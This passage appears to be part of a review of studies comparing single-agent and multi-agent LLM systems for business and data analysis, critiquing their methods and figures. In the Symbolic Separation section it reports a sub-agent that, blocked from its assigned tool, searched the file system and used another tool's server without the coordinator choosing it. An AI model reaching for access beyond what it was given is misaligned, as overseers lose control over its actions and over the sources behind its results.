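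*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian arm of the online retailer Rakuten, provides the most relevant comparison for business data. It presents a system of five agents that work one after another and compares it with a single agent that has the same model (GPT-4.1) and database tools, and one prompt covering every job. In the five-agent system, one agent writes and runs the SQL, another looks for patterns in the results, a third writes the answer, and the other two suggest follow-up questions and configure charts.

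| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of hallucination | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| Tests passed, out of 300 | 218 | 286 |
| Factual accuracy, out of 5 | 3.48 | 4.28 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.40 | 4.30 |
| Tokens per question | 10,200 | 30,800 |
| Average response time | 15.2 seconds | 23.8 seconds |

These are large gains, but the systems differed in more than the number of agents. Of the 68 extra passes, 19 came from security tests, in which the system had to block harmful or irrelevant requests. The five-agent system had a filter for such requests, which the researchers left out of the single agent. Without the security tests, the five-agent system passed 246 of 260 tests and the single agent passed 197, which reduces the lead from 22.6 to 18.8 percentage points. Nearly half of the remaining 49 extra passes came from multi-turn conversations and complex analyses.

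The five agents also used about three times as many tokens. Manoj and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same number of tokens, which it could have used to check its query and draft. Their results therefore don't show how much of any benefit came from dividing the work and how much came from the extra tokens.

They removed agents from the system to see what each contributed. The share of tests passed stayed at 95.3% every time, so the gain in passes must come from something all versions shared, such as the SQL agent, its instructions or the filter. The hallucination-free rate fell to 85.0% without the analysis agent and to 90.4% without the agent that writes the answer, but stayed at 93.0% without the other two. The analysis and writing stages seem to prevent some hallucinations, although the version without analysis kept 12 points of the 20-point lead.

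The hallucination rates don't capture errors caused by a wrong query, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each answer with the results of the system's own queries. An agent that reported a flat $35 after running the wrong query would count as free of hallucination. The 93.0% also covers only 205 core questions, and the rate for all 260 analytical questions was 89.2%. No whole number of answers out of 205 gives 93.0% (190 is 92.7% and 191 is 93.2%), so the figure fails the GRIM test, as do the other rates reported for these questions. The judge may have graded the answers more than once, or the rates may cover a different number of answers.

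Manoj and colleagues also conclude that the division of work matters more than the model. They base this on the five-agent system passing 79.7% of tests with Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, while the single GPT-4.1 agent passed 72.7%. The five-agent system led by 21 tests, but 19 of those could be security tests if it blocked every attack with Llama too. The hallucination-free rates were almost the same, at 74.2% for the five-agent system and 72.8% for the single agent. Replacing Llama with GPT-4.1 in the five-agent system raised that rate by 18.8 points, nearly as much as going from one agent to five.

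### Removing one stage at a time

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) relies entirely on removal tests. Its system answers questions such as "Which area in Washington has the most electric cars?" from public datasets. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a dataset, a third analyses it with Python, and a fourth writes the report. For each of 50 questions and five models, a judge compared the full system's report with one from a version lacking one agent. The percentages below are the full system's win rates, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means that removing the agent made no difference.

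| Model | No analysis agent: factual consistency | No analysis agent: completeness | No discovery agent: factual consistency | No discovery agent: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 82.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7% | 100.0% | 69.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 79.6% | 69.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 42.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 96.0% |

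The agents improved completeness at least as much as factual consistency for every model. So did the agents that clarify the question and write the report, although their effects varied more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the full system won only 53.1% of the factual consistency comparisons against the version without a report agent.

Montazeri and colleagues interpret GPT-4o Mini's 42% as a sign that this model depends on the analysis agent for factual accuracy. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the judge more often preferred the reports made without that agent. With 50 questions, the difference between 42% and 50% could also be due to chance.

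The removal tests are weaker evidence about dividing work than they seem. Only the analysis agent needed to run code, so removing it may also have removed the calculations. The versions without an analysis or discovery agent often produced no meaningful report. The judge scored factual consistency by whether a report agreed with itself and with its own analysis, not whether its numbers were right. The researchers removed only one agent at a time, so they never compared the full team with a single well-equipped agent.

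### More coverage, slightly less accuracy

Dividing an analysis into stages can make a report broader without making it more accurate. Yang, Deng and Kan tested this on daily market reports in *KAHAN*. Their system first calculates figures for each share index or bond, then compares pairs, then groups, then the whole market, and finally writes the report. The steps run in sequence with separate prompts, as in a pipeline, but they are not independent agents.

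| GPT-4o | Direct prompt | KAHAN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of 10 | 6.89 | 8.26 |
| Market indicators per report | 1.83 | 5.17 |
| Causal relationships per report | 1.53 | 4.87 |
| Claims that were correct | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The fall in factuality means that the share of wrong claims rose sixfold, from 0.3% to 1.8%. If the longer reports also contained more claims, the number of errors per report rose even more. With the other two models, factuality fell from 97.7% to 94.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and rose from 96.7% to 97.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. For all three models, a prompt that simply asked for step-by-step reasoning gave higher factuality than KAHAN but lower quality scores.

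The broader report may be worth the extra errors to a manager who would otherwise miss South's decline. But it is more complete at the expense of factuality, and the quality score alone would not show this.

### Describing the data before answering

A single model can also work in stages. In *Walk Before You Run*, Yuan, Ranka and colleagues asked models to describe a workbook before answering questions about it. The description lists the tables, what each column means, how the tables are related and any signs of poor data quality. For the shop, a model could note that the "Both" rows repeat the regional figures and that each average order value is based on a different number of orders. An agent that used this information would avoid double counting and the false $35.

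The researchers compared three conditions: no description, one that the model wrote itself, and a correct one that they supplied. Scores generally rose with better descriptions on a vitamin D study and 12 tasks from DSBench, especially the harder ones. They give these results for individual cases:

| Case | No description | Model's own | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, repairing a financial model | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
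| Claude Opus 4.6, allocating vehicles to depots | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same depot task | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Gemini did worse with the correct description than with its own. With the correct one, it sent surplus vehicles to the wrong depot and carried the error into the next question. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing the description had made Gemini examine the workbook more closely. This is plausible, but one or two questions are too few to establish it, and the conditions also used different numbers of tokens. The description has a practical advantage, since someone who knows the data but can't read code can correct it before the analysis begins.

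### Planning against checking

DiscRun-Bench, a data preparation benchmark, provides some evidence on whether planning ahead works better than checking afterwards. Its 33 tasks contain hidden problems, such as unconverted units and conflicting sources. For example, one file lists all the companies in the S&P 500 share index on a single line for each date. An agent that reads only the first name on each line would produce a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the index. The benchmark scores whether the output is right separately from whether the agent warns about the problem.

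In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a four-step procedure in which the model plans the work, carries it out, checks the answer and, if the check fails, tries again or asks for human help. The procedure raised the share of problems the model warned about from 0.74 to 0.90 and its average score from 0.71 to 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, scored 0.82 without the procedure at about four times the price.

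The researchers traced the rise in score to its sources:

| Source | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Planning | 57% |
| Accepting answers in a slightly wrong format | 48% |
| Checking and retrying | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −10% |

Nearly half of the gain therefore came from software that stopped rejecting acceptable answers rather than from better analysis. Checking contributed very little, probably because the checker read the submitted answer and tested the file format but did not rerun the analysis on the data. A checker that recalculated the figures might do better, though Chen and Arifuzzaman have not tested one. The procedure also failed to help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not make good use of the plan, and GPT-4o mini ran out of input space.

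### The same sub-agents with different access to data

A system with sub-agents can also perform well for reasons other than the division of work. *Symbolic Separation* (Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini, 2026) tested agents on sensor records from a supercomputer. Each system divided the work in the same way, among a coordinator, a sub-agent that retrieved data and another that ran code. The systems differed in how the retrieval agent reached the data. In the researchers' own system, EXASAGE Reflect Agent, the retrieval agent queried a graph of how machines, jobs and sensors relate, and a program rejected any query that broke the graph's rules. In the alternative, it read the raw files and worked out the relationships itself.

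| Tasks completed, out of 14 | Checked graph | Raw files |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 6 |

The researchers' main comparison, 12 against 6, uses the best model for each system. When the model was held constant, the checked graph greatly improved Qwen's results but worsened GPT-OSS's. In the task-by-task results for the two best combinations, the graph system gave no hallucinated answers and the raw-file system gave three.

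Davletiyarov and colleagues also ran a retrieval test of 75 questions. Reflect Agent got 66 right, an earlier single-pass tool using a graph got 42, and the raw-file tool got 36. They attribute the improvement to dividing retrieval into specialised stages. But Reflect Agent also added rule checks, retries and requests for clarification from the user, so we cannot tell from this test which change mattered. Fourteen tasks are also very few, and none of the systems worked without sub-agents.

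Using sub-agents also introduced new problems. One sub-agent could not retrieve data through its assigned tool, so it searched the file system, found the server for a different tool and used that instead. The resulting figures would have come from a source the coordinator had not chosen. On another task, a system retried 14 times and used 1.46 million tokens, 96% of them in the coordinator, without producing an answer.

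### One agent and several on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) addressed the budget problem that weakens the Rakuten comparison by giving every system the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They varied only the model and how the agents worked together. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents under a coordinator, agents that talk to one another directly, and a mixture of the last two. The study covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

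| Task | Change from a single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | Under a coordinator |
| Web research | +9.2% | Talking directly |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70% | All four kinds |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, and dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with too little to follow the whole chain. Teams also did worse on tasks with many tools, for a similar reason. A question about revenue in 12 regions resembles the finance task, while repairing a workbook in which each correction affects the next is more like the planning task.

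Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower scores once a single agent got more than about 45% right. Several of the agents in the benchmarks described earlier exceed that level. But Montazeri and colleagues conclude that specialised agents help however strong the model is, and the single agent at Rakuten passed 72.7% of tests and still scored lower than the team. Neither study held the budget fixed, which may explain the disagreement. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in scores. That model did, however, pick the best design for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it.

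They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator kept this to 4.4-fold because the coordinator could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures refer to errors in the record of the agents' work. They can't describe wrong final answers, because if a single agent fails on more than 6% of tasks, a 17-fold increase would take the failure rate above 100%. Many of the recorded errors evidently never reach the answer, since the coordinated teams did so well on finance. The comparison still favours checking partial results before combining them.

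### When a reported error counts as a hallucination

Errors in agents' messages are also hard to count, because agents discuss one another's mistakes. Suppose one sub-agent writes "North took $4,400" and another replies "The first report gives North $4,400, but the table has $7,200." The reply contains a false figure but does not state it as a finding, so it isn't a numerical hallucination. A judge that flags every figure contradicting the data would count the reply as a hallucination.

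Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this mistake in his own research. In his main experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent had instructions to use the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. In an earlier version of the study, he had interpreted a similar rise as evidence that errors spread from agent to agent.

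For the new version, three model judges reread the saved messages and separated errors that an agent asserted from errors that it attributed to someone else. The rate of false statements that a simple judge would flag is the sum of the two, so the effect of sharing messages splits in the same way:

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

Sharing messages made agents mention wrong values much more often but did not detectably increase the number of wrong values they asserted. Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors had spread.

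The main result does not rule out errors spreading. It rests on only ten trials with shared messages, and the prompts told agents to point out discrepancies, which an ordinary reporting pipeline may not do. Llama agents adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 such messages. In a later set of trials, assertions of wrong values fell by 0.0505 when an error counted only if both judges agreed, but rose by 0.0161 when one judge was enough. No human has yet checked the judges' labels.
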